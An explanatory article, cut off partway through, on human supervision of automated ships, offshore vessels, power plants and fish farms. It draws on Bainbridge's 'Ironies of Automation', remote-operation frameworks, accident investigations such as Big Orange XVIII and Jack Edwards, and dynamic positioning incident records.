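# Human oversight of autonomous systems in shipping, offshore work, energy and aquaculture

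## What operators do when automation runs the ship or plant

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person sets goals for machinery that mostly runs itself, monitors it, and steps in when it goes wrong. Power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades, and ships have long carried autopilots. The same arrangement now extends to offshore vessels that hold position by computer, fish farms whose staff feed the pens from an office on land, and a small number of ships whose designers want nobody on the bridge. The operator is the person who monitors, directs or takes over such a system, on site or remotely. Owners and regulators often count the operator as a safeguard because they expect that if the automation fails, somebody will notice and fix the problem. Whether this is justified depends largely on what the operator's job involves.

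### Four workplaces

A navigator supervises an automatic collision-avoidance system, either on the bridge or in a remote operation centre, which is a control room away from the vessel. Another ship approaches from starboard, and the collision regulations give it right of way. The software picks a turn to starboard that will pass behind the other ship and starts to carry it out. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, sketched a display for this situation. A solid green line marks the chosen course, with a certainty figure beside it. Dashed green lines mark other manoeuvres that the rules permit, and yellow and red lines mark those that break them. The navigator can click on a different line or, as a last resort, take the joystick. So the software selects the manoeuvre and the navigator decides whether it stands, and if both get it wrong the cost is a collision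 or a grounding. (Porathe's display was a concept on paper, and he had not yet consulted any users about it.)

A supply vessel working beside an oil platform has to stay within reach of the crane without touching the structure. In dynamic positioning (DP), a computer holds the vessel's position and heading without anchors by continuously adjusting the force and direction of each thruster. The DP operator chooses the position and heading, decides which position sensors to rely on, judges whether the weather still allows the work, and stops the work if it does not. An error can make the vessel hit the platform. Moving away can also be dangerous, because a vessel supporting divers drags their lifelines with it.

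In a power plant, automatic controllers hold temperature, pressure and output near their set values, and protection systems shut equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a typical division of labour in process plants, where normal running and shut-down may be automatic while operators handle start-up and abnormal conditions manually. Work in grid control rooms is divided similarly. Relays disconnect a faulty line before anyone could react, and operators decide which generators to reschedule, which lines to take out for repair and, if necessary, which customers to cut off. Errors can damage a turbine, black out a region or, at a nuclear plant, damage the reactor core.

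On some fish farms, operators manage feeding from shore. Machinery on a barge blows pellets through pipes into the pens, and software sets the ration from estimates of the number and size of the fish and the water temperature. The operator watches underwater cameras and decides when to slow down, stop or override the programme. Overfeeding wastes expensive feed and fouls the seabed, while underfeeding slows growth. If the fish stop eating because they are short of oxygen and the operator doesn't notice, the whole pen of fish can die.

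The time operators have to react and the consequences of reacting late differ between industries. A ten-minute delay on a fish farm usually wastes some feed, while a vessel may hit the platform if its dynamic positioning (DP) operator reacts one minute late.

### The terms

All four people do supervisory control, in which automation performs the task while an operator watches, sets goals and intervenes when needed. For example, a DP operator enters a new heading and lets the computer work the thrusters. A decision support system only warns, explains or recommends, and leaves the decision to the operator. Feeding software, for instance, may suggest a smaller ration for one pen and wait for someone to agree. Such a system can add to the operator's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and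 also had to check the computer.

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A navigator sees an echo on the radar, recognises it as a trawler with its nets out, and expects it to keep wandering slowly across the fairway. A navigator can also notice the echo without recognising that it is a trawler.

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and how it responds to the operator's commands. In automatic position mode, a DP system's computer counteracts wind and current. In joystick mode, it applies the thrust the operator asks for, and the vessel drifts when the operator lets go of the stick. An operator who has lost track of the mode can give a sensible command and get the wrong result.

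How the operator gets control depends on who detects the problem. In a handover, the automation detects it and passes control to the operator, as when collision-avoidance software finds no safe manoeuvre and sounds an alarm. In a takeover, the operator detects it and takes control, perhaps because a camera shows a kayak that the software has not registered. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, sort events on remotely supervised ships into five cases: the system detects a hazard and offers a plan that the operator accepts; it offers a plan that the operator rejects; it detects a hazard but has no plan; only the operator detects the hazard; or neither does. In three of the five cases, the operator ends up steering the ship by hand.

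Automation bias means following a system's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. Zhang and colleagues describe one such error, in which an operator with an incomplete picture approves a plan that does not fit the situation. Silence is probably harder to check than advice, since a screen with no alerts looks the same whether the water is empty or the sensors have missed a boat. Designers mostly respond by increasing transparency, which is how much a system shows the operator about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Porathe's coloured lines are one attempt at this.

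### Control from a distance

An operator ashore can intervene to different degrees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines four kinds of involvement in its vocabulary for autonomous ships. *CMOROC Appendix A* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), the glossary to a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), reproduces these definitions.

| Kind | What the operator does | Example |
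|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Issues instructions to the whole fleet, much like a master's standing orders | Telling every ship to slow down in fog |
| Tactical control | Changes a goal or limit from which the software works out its own decision | Raising the minimum passing distance, or naming a new port and letting the ship plan the route |
| Direct control | Sets one specific function or parameter | Moving a waypoint, or overriding which generator is on standby |
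| Monitoring | Watches without influencing any necessary process | Adjusting a camera, or checking a trend in performance |

A mistake in tactical control may not show immediately. If a navigator sets the minimum passing distance too small, the error has no effect until the ship next meets another vessel, and by then someone else may be on watch. Staff may also have different powers. EMSA's table of roles lists monitoring for the remote navigator, and direct control for the remote senior navigator and the fleet supervisor, so in some centres the person who notices a problem may first have to fetch a colleague.

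Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* that EMSA's risk assessment method distinguishes active from passive monitoring. An operator on passive standby can receive a handover from the system but can hardly initiate a takeover, because they are not watching. Active monitoring also becomes intermittent when one person has many ships. The research project MUNIN, in which Porathe took part, planned for up to six ships per operator in quiet conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe a scheme in which an operator inspects each of six ships for about ten minutes every hour, which leaves each ship with only its alarms for protection for the other fifty minutes or so.

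A different scheme classifies whole ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, drew it up in 2018 for a review of how its existing rules would apply to a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), its term for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. It has four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree one: a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support.
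- Degree two: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
- Degree three: a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship.

IMO (2018) called the degrees of autonomy non-hierarchical, although their numbering can suggest a ranking, and noted that a ship might operate at more than one during a single voyage. The degrees also combine two different criteria, since degrees two and three differ in whether there is crew on board, while degree four is defined by what the software can do. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, concluded after talking to shipping companies and researchers that no single degree will fit a whole ship, because navigation, propulsion and machinery will each have their own level of automation. IMO's 2026 *International Code of Safety for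 Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* accordingly calls for a description of which functions are autonomous or remotely operated in each mode of operation.

For judging oversight, a more useful measure is time. Jung and colleagues take one from the research project AUTOSHIP. Each subsystem has a response deadline, the time within which someone must respond for the ship to stay safe. Each operator has a maximum response time, which covers reaching the control station, gaining situation awareness and being ready to act. The arrangement is acceptable only if

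maximum response time ≤ response deadline.

An alarm about slowly rising engine temperature might leave an engineer 20 minutes to respond, which is enough time to get up from a rest and walk to the console. When suction from a nearby bank or the seabed suddenly acts on a ship, a navigator has less than a minute to respond and must already be at the console. A resting operator can therefore be an adequate safeguard for the engine but useless for the steering.

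### Bainbridge's argument

Comparing these times assumes that an operator who has reached the desk can do the job. Bainbridge's paper, which is mainly about process plants, gives reasons to doubt this.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. The designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. The larger problem is that the designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator loses the easy parts of the work and is left to monitor the automation and deal with the hardest cases, the abnormal conditions it cannot handle.

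Operators need manual skill when they take over from automation. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. This skill, especially the timing, fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when he takes over. He then has to wait for feedback after every move, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave him less skilled and busier.

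Operators need to understand the process they oversee. They learn it by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it readily only if they use it often. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Plans for remote shipping similarly rely on experience gained at sea. Jung and colleagues want remote operators to hold a seagoing officer's certificate before they train for the control room, and Porathe asks how long it will take such an officer, once ashore, to forget how a big ship behaves in heavy seas.

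Operators also rely on running knowledge, their picture of what the plant is doing now. It consists more of predictions and decisions they have already made than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called away from another task by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act with very little knowledge of the plant's current state.

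Bainbridge thought that even plain monitoring runs into these problems. She cites vigilance experiments by Mackworth in which people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but somebody still has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a slow failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if the owner installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not have a sound basis for doing so.

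In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concludes that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control could do. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and inexpensive. Where failures develop within seconds, she recommends an automatic response, and she advises against building the plant if that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For processes between these two cases, operators need regular practice, either through hands-on control during each shift or on a simulator. Training for unforeseen faults can only teach general strategies. The most successful automation, in which operators seldom have to intervene, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

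This argument rests on a modest number of studies and a good deal of observation, and it applies more strongly in some settings than in others. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice through their ordinary work. The argument is strongest for operations that cannot simply switch off, such as a DP vessel with divers below or a ship in a narrow strait. A fish farm can usually stop feeding for an hour with little harm. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited the argument with case studies from three technology-dependent fields, looking for ironies that persist. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the remedies. It argues that training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people perform as a liability to control, although few of these measures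 would work if people could not adapt.

### What a successful intervention requires

Suppose that a position sensor on the vessel beside the platform starts to drift. The DP computer trusts the sensor and moves the vessel to match, so the screen shows it holding station while it creeps towards the steel. For the operator to prevent a collision, five things have to happen in order. The operator has to notice, perhaps by looking out of the window. The operator has to understand that the sensor is at fault and the thrusters are doing exactly what the computer tells them. Next comes a decision, either to reject the sensor or to abandon the job and pull away. The operator has to act on it, with the right command in the right mode. Finally the vessel has to respond, and several thousand tonnes take a while to stop. All of this has to fit into the time before contact:

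notice + understand + decide + act + system response ≤ time available.

An intervention that requires several steps is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each of five steps succeeded 95 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole intervention would succeed only about 77 times in 100. These figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, since an operator who has misunderstood the fault will probably also decide wrongly. But the example shows why a good record on one step, such as noticing alarms, is not evidence that the operator will save the ship.

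Designers cannot always give operators enough time to respond. Porathe proposes a display that opens when an alarm sounds, shows the situation and the software's intended action, and counts down to the moment when the operator must choose. He means it for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and would leave the software fully responsible for anything faster. He notes that the display opens only if the software has recognised a problem, and helps only if the diagnosis is right. It would therefore not open in the case of the drifting sensor.

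## Accident investigations: how oversight failed in particular cases

After a serious accident, investigators use radar tracks, recorder data and the crew's accounts to reconstruct the sequence of events. Their reports describe, often minute by minute, how operators tried to recover a failing automated system and where those attempts failed. One of the clearest cases, from 2009, involved nothing more advanced than an autopilot.

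### Big Orange XVIII

In the early hours of 8 June 2009, Big Orange XVIII, a 74-metre vessel that supplied chemicals for treating oil wells, was heading for a job at Ekofisk, a field in the Norwegian North Sea where bridges join a cluster of platforms. Conditions were easy, with a full moon and a light breeze, according to Meland's *Vessel collision with 2/4 W*. Seventeen minutes after the captain took command, the vessel ran into Ekofisk 2/4-W, a three-legged platform that normally has nobody on it. The Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) and now Havtil, established this sequence in its investigation.

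| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:40 | Ekofisk Radar, the field's traffic monitoring station, tells the vessel to get ready. The second mate, on his first trip aboard, calls the captain to the bridge. |
| 04:00 | The captain takes over, asks to enter the 500-metre safety zone around the platforms, and switches the steering from autopilot to manual. |
| 04:02 | A client's representative phones. The captain switches the autopilot back on, goes to the adjoining radio room, talks for about 30 seconds and returns. He leaves the autopilot on. |
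| 04:06–04:08 | The vessel reaches 8.4 knots, above the limit of 8. A speed alarm goes off at Ekofisk Radar and nobody reacts. |
| 04:11 | Ekofisk Radar gives permission to enter. The second mate has been through the entry checklist, which has a tick against "Auto Pilot Off". |
| 04:13 | The captain slows down so that he can turn and back in towards platform 2/4-X. The vessel does not respond to the controls and carries on towards the platforms. |
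| 04:14–04:16 | He turns both thruster handles round and applies full power to stop. The vessel speeds up. He activates the emergency steering and uses the bow thrusters. The vessel passes under a bridge and clears an accommodation rig by 4 to 10 metres. |
| 04:17 | The vessel hits 2/4-W at about 9.7 knots. |

None of the 21 people on board was hurt. The collision pushed in the bow by about two metres and tore braces off the platform, and ConocoPhillips, which ran the field, permanently closed 2/4-W. The accident could easily have been much worse, because the vessel carried up to six times the energy that several of the platforms in its path were designed to withstand. The accommodation rig had room for 290 people, and Havtil was not sure that the rig would have survived a hit.

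The full reverse listed in the table made the vessel go faster. Big Orange XVIII had azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel horizontally and can push in any direction. To stop such a vessel, the navigator turns the handles 180 degrees so that the thrusters push backwards, then adds power. With the autopilot on, the thrusters stayed locked to the set course however the captain turned the handles, but they still responded to his power setting. His attempt to go full astern therefore increased the power ahead. Havtil puts the speed at 6 to 7 knots as the vessel passed the accommodation rig and at 9.7 knots on impact. Energy rises with the square of speed, so his attempt to stop roughly doubled the energy of the collision. The bow thrusters were little help because they could not change the vessel's heading above 5 knots.

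### Why the captain suspected a technical fault

The captain had about four minutes to switch off the autopilot, which would have given him back his steering, but he believed the steering had broken down. Havtil records this belief without analysing it. It was a reasonable guess on the evidence he had.

He had switched to manual steering at 04:00, then back to autopilot during a brief interruption for a phone call that had nothing to do with steering. His second mate had ticked the autopilot as off. The handles had no effect on direction, just as they would if the steering were broken. The vessel then accelerated when he ordered it to stop, which looks much more like a serious malfunction than normal autopilot operation. Every attempt to regain control gave him more evidence for his mistaken belief that the equipment was broken. Acting on that belief, he activated the emergency steering,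 tried the bow thrusters and reported over the radio, "We have lost power".

Other people went on believing this for hours. At 04:56 the rescue coordination centre told the regulator that a vessel had lost engine power and drifted under a platform. At 07:10 ConocoPhillips was still describing a loss of power followed by a collision at about 4.5 knots, less than half the actual speed. Later tests of the steering system and thrusters found no fault.

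Losing track of the mode in this way is usually called mode confusion. It is a problem for anyone who relies on the operator as a safeguard. The captain was at the controls, noticed the problem at once and acted quickly, and his commands were sensible for manual steering. His only failure was that he didn't understand what was wrong, and because of this his speed and determination made the outcome worse.

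### The ticked box and the earlier collision

Nearly all the other safeguards on the approach to Ekofisk relied on people carrying out checks. The entry checklist included switching off the autopilot and testing the normal and emergency manoeuvring systems, and the crew had ticked all of these items. Havtil found that they had ticked specified checks without carrying them out. They also skipped a test of the dynamic positioning system that was due before they entered the zone. The captain said he had meant to do it about 350 metres from the platform, but he never did. Any test that moved the handles after 04:02 would probably have revealed that the autopilot was on while there was still plenty of open water.

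Havtil does not say when the second mate ticked "Auto Pilot Off". If he ticked it between 04:00 and 04:02, the entry was correct at the time. A checklist records the equipment's state at one moment, and a mode can change a minute later.

It was also hard for the second mate to catch the mistake, because he was new, his training on board had fallen short of the shipping company's own requirements, and the captain had not divided the work clearly between them. In comments attached to the investigation report, the Norwegian Maritime Authority recommends that the mate steer and the captain check when they share the bridge, because a young mate may find it hard to correct a captain. On Big Orange XVIII, the captain steered and the mate checked. The captain had also rested for only 8.5 hours on average, when the rules required at least 10.

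Two people were on the night shift at Ekofisk Radar. They let the vessel in without making sure that the crew had done the tests, and they did not warn the crew that its course pointed straight at the platforms. ConocoPhillips acknowledged that its procedures did not fully explain how to deal with a speeding vessel and that the radar staff lacked maritime expertise. The radar staff had a chance to help when the speed alarm sounded, before they gave permission at 04:11. Havtil found it hard to see what they could have done to stop the accident after that.

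The Big Orange XVIII accident resembled one in March 2004, when the supply vessel Far Symphony hit the drilling rig West Venture on the Troll field, also in the Norwegian North Sea. Far Symphony's autopilot was on, but the officer on watch was convinced that it was off. He had not gone through the whole entry checklist, and the investigation concluded that doing so would have revealed that the autopilot was on. Telling crews to complete the checklist is not enough to prevent such accidents, because the crew of Big Orange XVIII handed over a completed one five years later.

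Havtil criticises Wilhelmsen Ship Management, the company that ran Big Orange XVIII, for not building the lessons of Far Symphony into its routines. There had also been a warning at Ekofisk itself, where the supply vessel Ocean Carrier struck a bridge in June 2005. ConocoPhillips's investigators then recommended tighter control of vessels, including those entering the safety zone or navigating on autopilot. ConocoPhillips revised its manual but did not fully carry out the measures, and one recommendation in its 2009 investigation largely repeats one from 2005.

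Poor follow-up is therefore part of the explanation, but the remedy itself was also weak. A checklist item works only if the officer looks, and an officer who is already sure that the autopilot is off has little reason to look. Even with the checklist item, the handles could still stop working while somebody was using them.

### A display that changed mode by itself

The captain of Big Orange XVIII changed the mode himself and forgot, but on the cruise ship Royal Majesty the equipment changed mode automatically. The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, off Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 1997 that the antenna cable had come loose from the ship's GPS receiver within about an hour of departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and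 speed without accounting for wind or current. It signalled the change with a brief beep and the small letters "DR" on its display. The displayed position kept updating as usual, and the autopilot steered by it.

The error grew for about 34 hours, until the ship was some 17 nautical miles off its route. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so each plot repeated the error. They did not compare these positions with those from an independent radio positioning system on the bridge. Near the coast, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and mistook it for the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had.

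Extra time helps operators only once they have started to suspect a problem. The captain of Big Orange XVIII had an unmistakable sign that something was wrong and four minutes to respond. Royal Majesty's officers had a day and a half, but they saw no sign strong enough to make them doubt the display.

### Jack Edwards: a real fault and a mode error together

Investigators had much better data on the March 2024 collision of the Jack Edwards, an 85-metre offshore supply vessel. The NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025) draws on recordings of the rudder orders, the rudders' responses and which of the two bridge consoles had control.

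On the voyage from Louisiana to Guyana, the steering system set off dozens of alarms a day, and the second mate told investigators that "you'd be hard pressed to know what was an important alarm". Shipyard staff had told the crew the alarms were normal. The day before arrival, the chief mate noticed that he had to hold about 8 degrees of starboard rudder to go straight. He wrote this in the watch record, and the master told him it was normal for this vessel. The chief mate had been aboard only two weeks and did not argue. Nobody on the bridge told the chief engineer, and the daily checklist for critical equipment listed no deficiencies.

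On the evening of 17 March the vessel was approaching Georgetown, heading for a channel only 45 metres wide, and the second mate could not keep it from falling off to port. The chief mate, who had blamed the second mate's inexperience, took the controls and had the same difficulty. At 22:50:41 he ordered the tunnel thrusters started, though under company rules they should have been running throughout the approach. The second mate went to the aft console to start them and said he did not know how. At about the same time, control of the rudders and engines moved to the aft console, the propellers went to zero thrust, and the vessel began turning to port.

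The chief mate was still at the forward console with the rudder lever hard over to starboard. He reported that he had full rudder on and was losing his heading, but the lever no longer controlled the rudder. The master worked out what had probably happened, went to the forward console and pressed the emergency takeover button, which restored control after 57 seconds. By then the Jack Edwards was crossing in front of an outbound cargo ship, the Julie C, which struck it at 22:53:19. Two people on the Jack Edwards had minor injuries, and the damage came to about $1 million.

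The NTSB concluded that the second mate probably took control on purpose without understanding what he was doing. It considered an accidental press unlikely because taking control required pressing one button twice, making a selection on a touch screen, or lifting a protective cover and pressing the emergency button. The investigators blamed his training, most of which had taken place while the vessel was tied up at the shipyard.

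To the chief mate, the degraded steering gear and the disconnected lever looked like the same problem, because both made the vessel pull to port against starboard rudder. After days of bad steering, he had good reason to read the last minute as more of the same. The real fault thus helped to hide a mode error, whereas on Big Orange XVIII a mode error had looked like a fault in equipment that was working properly. Because of the steering fault, the chief mate was still unsure whether the rudders would respond when the master gave him control back, and he tried to steer with the engines.

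The master noticed the problem, understood it and acted within a minute, as owners hope an operator will, but it was too late for the vessel to get clear.

NTSB had previously investigated a similar accident, the 2017 collision between the US destroyer John S McCain and the tanker Alnic MC. It found that the collision followed an inadvertent transfer of steering control and a "perceived loss of steering", according to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*. In both investigations, NTSB criticised the crew for reconfiguring critical controls close to other ships.

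### Statfjord A: the right command and too little thrust

In 2019 the supply vessel Sjoborg was transferring cargo alongside Statfjord A, a platform in the northern North Sea. According to the PSA, the vessel lost power to two of its three bow thrusters, drifted and hit the platform. A diesel hose hit a crew member in the face. The collision also damaged one of the platform's lifeboat stations. This left too few lifeboat places for the 276 people on board, so helicopters had to take 218 of them to other installations.

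The causes were mostly technical. Faulty components flooded a network in the vessel's blackout safety system with traffic, and the main switchboard lost its measurement of the electrical frequency. A load-reduction mode then came on and limited all the thrusters to 10–15 per cent of maximum output. Two of them also shut down automatically.

Load reduction cuts the thrusters' power demand before an overload of the generators can black out the whole vessel. On Sjoborg, the automation did this while the vessel needed the thrust to stay off the platform. Because the frequency measurement had failed, the automation may have been reacting to missing data rather than a real overload, though this is unclear from the PSA's summary.

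It is hard to blame an operator for failing to rescue a vessel in this state, because even an immediate diagnosis and the perfect command would have left them with perhaps a tenth of the usual force. The most important human decision was the earlier one to work on the windward side of the platform, where the wind pushes a vessel that loses thrust into the structure. On the sheltered side, the vessel would have tended to drift away. The PSA lists this choice as a direct cause of the accident, alongside the lack of thrust. It found no breach of the regulations but asked for better compliance with the guidelines for the specific activity. Equinor, which runs Statfjord, concluded from its own investigation that the industry should pay more attention to how DP systems are integrated with the rest of the vessel.

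### Lake Erie: nobody looking

In the accidents so far, a person was at the controls. On 10 August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over a research craft whose remote pilot was at home.

The craft was a SeaTrac SP-48, shaped like a surfboard and less than five metres long, owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The local television station WTOL reported that researchers had positioned it on the Saturday evening and planned to guide it towards shore the next morning to collect water samples, as part of monitoring for harmful algae. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* says it was in "adapted hold", a mode in which it returned to preset waypoints by itself if it drifted outside a 150-foot radius (about 46 metres) that the pilot had set. The pilot monitored it passively. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls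 for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that its navigational cameras were off.

At about 19:12, roughly an hour before sunset, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at around 20 knots hit the craft. The impact threw the skipper to the deck. He got up and stopped the engines, with the remains of the craft jammed in one of the propellers. He had minor injuries, the boat needed about $100,000 of repairs, and the $186,000 craft was a total loss. On the Monday morning, local authorities were still dealing with an unidentified object under a boat, until NOAA claimed it. According to an official incident log (NOAA, 2024), the Coast Guard asked that day about the craft's lighting and collision avoidance system.

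The NTSB completed its investigation in October 2026. The skipper had six decades of boating experience, and the investigators did not expect him to have seen the craft. Only about a foot of its hull stood above the water, in three-foot waves, and the hull was fibreglass, which would have given little radar echo. AIS, the radio system through which vessels broadcast their identity and position, would have shown him the craft, but his AIS, radar and chart plotter were off. The rules did not require them for a boat the size of his.

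The NTSB also faulted NOAA for not properly assessing the risk of leaving the craft in an area with regular recreational traffic. The craft had no proper lookout, and passive monitoring was not enough to operate it safely there.

Hold mode controlled drift. According to the investigation, the pilot was responsible for keeping a lookout for other boats, but he had switched to a way of working in which he did not keep one. A pilot who glanced at the position now and then might have been a good safeguard if drift had been the only hazard.

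More attentive monitoring might still have failed. A boat at 20 knots covers a nautical mile in three minutes, so if a camera close to the water had picked it up a mile away, the pilot would have had only that long to notice it, judge its course and either manoeuvre a small craft or use its signals. This is probably why so much of the investigation concerns making the craft easier for others to see.

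On 27 October 2026 NTSB issued six recommendations, which Boating Industry summarises by recipient:

- SeaTrac should change the design of the SP-48 so that other mariners can perceive it more easily.
- NOAA should revise its policies to make sure that its uncrewed vessels are perceptible, and test whether the kinds of vessel usually found in an area can detect them. It should also monitor each craft at a level that fits its actual autonomy, its operating area and its mode.
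- The US Coast Guard should issue national standards for how perceptible such vessels are, how well they avoid collisions and how safely they navigate, and should write these standards into regulations. NTSB had found no industry-wide standards of this kind for US inland and territorial waters.

The recommendation on monitoring matters most for human oversight. It bases the amount of monitoring on what the automation does not do in its current mode and surroundings, so a craft that can safely hold position alone in empty water may need a continuous lookout near a marina. It does not specify how often a pilot must look or how quickly he must be able to respond, which are matters for the rules on remote operation centres.

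Practice is already different elsewhere on the Great Lakes, where the Coast Guard tried out six uncrewed sailing craft from April to November 2026, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). They are twice the length of the SP-48, carry radar, AIS and a camera, and have pilots in control centres around the clock. The description leaves out how many craft each pilot watches at once, so it is hard to judge how much attention each craft gets.

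### How far the evidence reaches

Investigations are best at establishing how an accident happened and in what order, but how well they do this depends on what was recorded. The monitoring data from the Jack Edwards show that control moved between consoles and for how long. Big Orange XVIII had no equipment for logging commands at its steering console, so the account of what the captain did with the handles comes from the people on the bridge. The rest of the evidence, a radar track of the vessel's course and tests that found the steering in working order, is consistent with their account.

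Explanations of why people acted as they did are less reliable. The mandate for the Big Orange XVIII investigation excluded analysis of human, technical and organisational factors, and Havtil based its account of events on the internal investigations of the companies involved. Its report establishes that the captain left the autopilot on and suspected a technical fault, but it does not examine what the console showed him about the mode or why he did not notice it, which are the first things a designer would want to know.

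Accident investigations cannot show how often operators succeed. A captain who returns from a phone call, finds that the control handles don't respond and switches off the autopilot will not normally be the subject of an accident report. Meland cites a PSA count of 26 collisions between visiting vessels and installations off Norway in 2001–11. Suppose, for simplicity, that in each case the crew failed to correct an error in time. If crews had caught another 26 such errors, their success rate would be 50 per cent, and if they had caught 2,600, it would be 99 per cent. The 26 accident reports would be the same in either case. Databases that also include incidents without damage give a somewhat better indication of the success rate.

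An investigation also cannot test what would have happened otherwise, although reports often make claims about it. The captain of the Sage Catherine Lane engaged a faulty autopilot and left the wheelhouse, and the vessel turned sharply and ran aground. The NTSB wrote that he could have taken control if he had stayed. That may be right, but the captain of Big Orange XVIII was standing at his controls and had four minutes to regain control, and he still did not.

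An autopilot that disengages when somebody pushes the handles hard over would probably have saved Big Orange XVIII. But it might also disengage when somebody leans on a handle in a narrow channel, and if the crew did not notice, nobody would be steering the vessel. To find out whether this design loses fewer ships than one that stays engaged, someone has to test both with operators.

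## Incident databases: what the records of dynamic positioning show

Most failures of automation at sea do no damage, so accident investigators never look at them. Dynamic positioning (DP) is unusual because it has a long record of such failures. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body for companies that work offshore, has collected confidential reports from DP vessels for more than thirty years, and it asks for minor faults as well as accidents. The reports are short and voluntary, but IMCA now receives about two hundred a year, enough to see which failures recur and to ask how often people cause them.

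### How a DP system holds position

A DP computer tracks the vessel's position using position references such as satellite receivers, acoustic beacons on the seabed, a weighted wire whose angle gives the offset, and lasers that measure the distance to a reflector on the platform. Other sensors measure heading, motion and wind. The controller uses these readings to work out which forces would push the vessel off position, then commands the thrusters to counteract them (Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues, 2021, *Determining the likelihood of incidents caused by human error during dynamic positioning*).

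The controller also runs a mathematical model of the vessel, which predicts from the wind and the thrust where the vessel should be a moment later. It then corrects the prediction with the measurements. In simplified form,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for a less reliable reference. If the difference in brackets exceeds a set limit, the controller rejects the reference. This protects the vessel from a satellite receiver that suddenly jumps 20 metres. A sensor that drifts slowly can stay under the limit, and a perfectly good sensor can exceed it if the prediction is wrong.

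The thrusters control movement on three axes: surge (forwards and backwards), sway (sideways) and yaw (heading). The operator can switch each axis off separately.

Vessels that do dangerous work have spare equipment, arranged so that one fault cannot disable all of it. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance Part 1* defines the worst case failure as the single failure with the greatest effect on DP capability. A vessel of equipment class 2 should hold position after any single fault in an active component, such as a generator. A class 3 vessel should also hold position after a fault in a fixed component, such as a pipe, or the loss of a whole compartment to fire or flooding.

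The U.S. Coast Guard's *Intro to DP Systems* (2019) lists the operator as part of a DP system. If the vessel loses position, the operator has to stop the work, warn everyone involved and usually steer the vessel clear by joystick.

### Drift-off and drive-off

In a drift-off, the thrusters no longer produce enough force, and wind, waves and current carry the vessel away. The Sjoborg drifted into Statfjord A this way in 2019. In a drive-off, the thrusters push the vessel away because the controller has the wrong position or a thruster has failed at high power.

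IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes a drift-off that ended harmlessly. A class 3 vessel lost all power 100 metres from a floating production vessel. The crew had positioned it so that the weather would carry it away from the other vessel, and it drifted 2 nautical miles in the two hours before the engineers restarted the engines.

The bulletin also describes a small drive-off in a wind farm. A crane blocked the laser's view of its reflector on a turbine, and when the crane moved away, the laser locked on to a different reflector at a similar distance and bearing. The controller then moved the vessel 4.5 metres to match. The senior operator took over by joystick and left the wind farm. Whenever the crew repeated the sequence, the same thing happened unless they deselected the laser as soon as it lost its reflector.

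These two failures make different demands on an operator. In a blackout, as at Statfjord A, the crew's earlier choice of position matters most. In a drive-off, the vessel may have plenty of thrust, but the operator has to realise that the computer is wrong while the vessel is already moving under power.

### One visible line of alarms

Another event in the bulletin involved a supply vessel handling cargo on the sheltered side of an installation, in a 3.2-metre swell and about 28 knots of wind. Its position references were two satellite receivers, a radar and a laser. The vessel had quite often moved 3 to 5 metres out of position. The master and the operators accepted this because any drift would take the vessel away from the installation.

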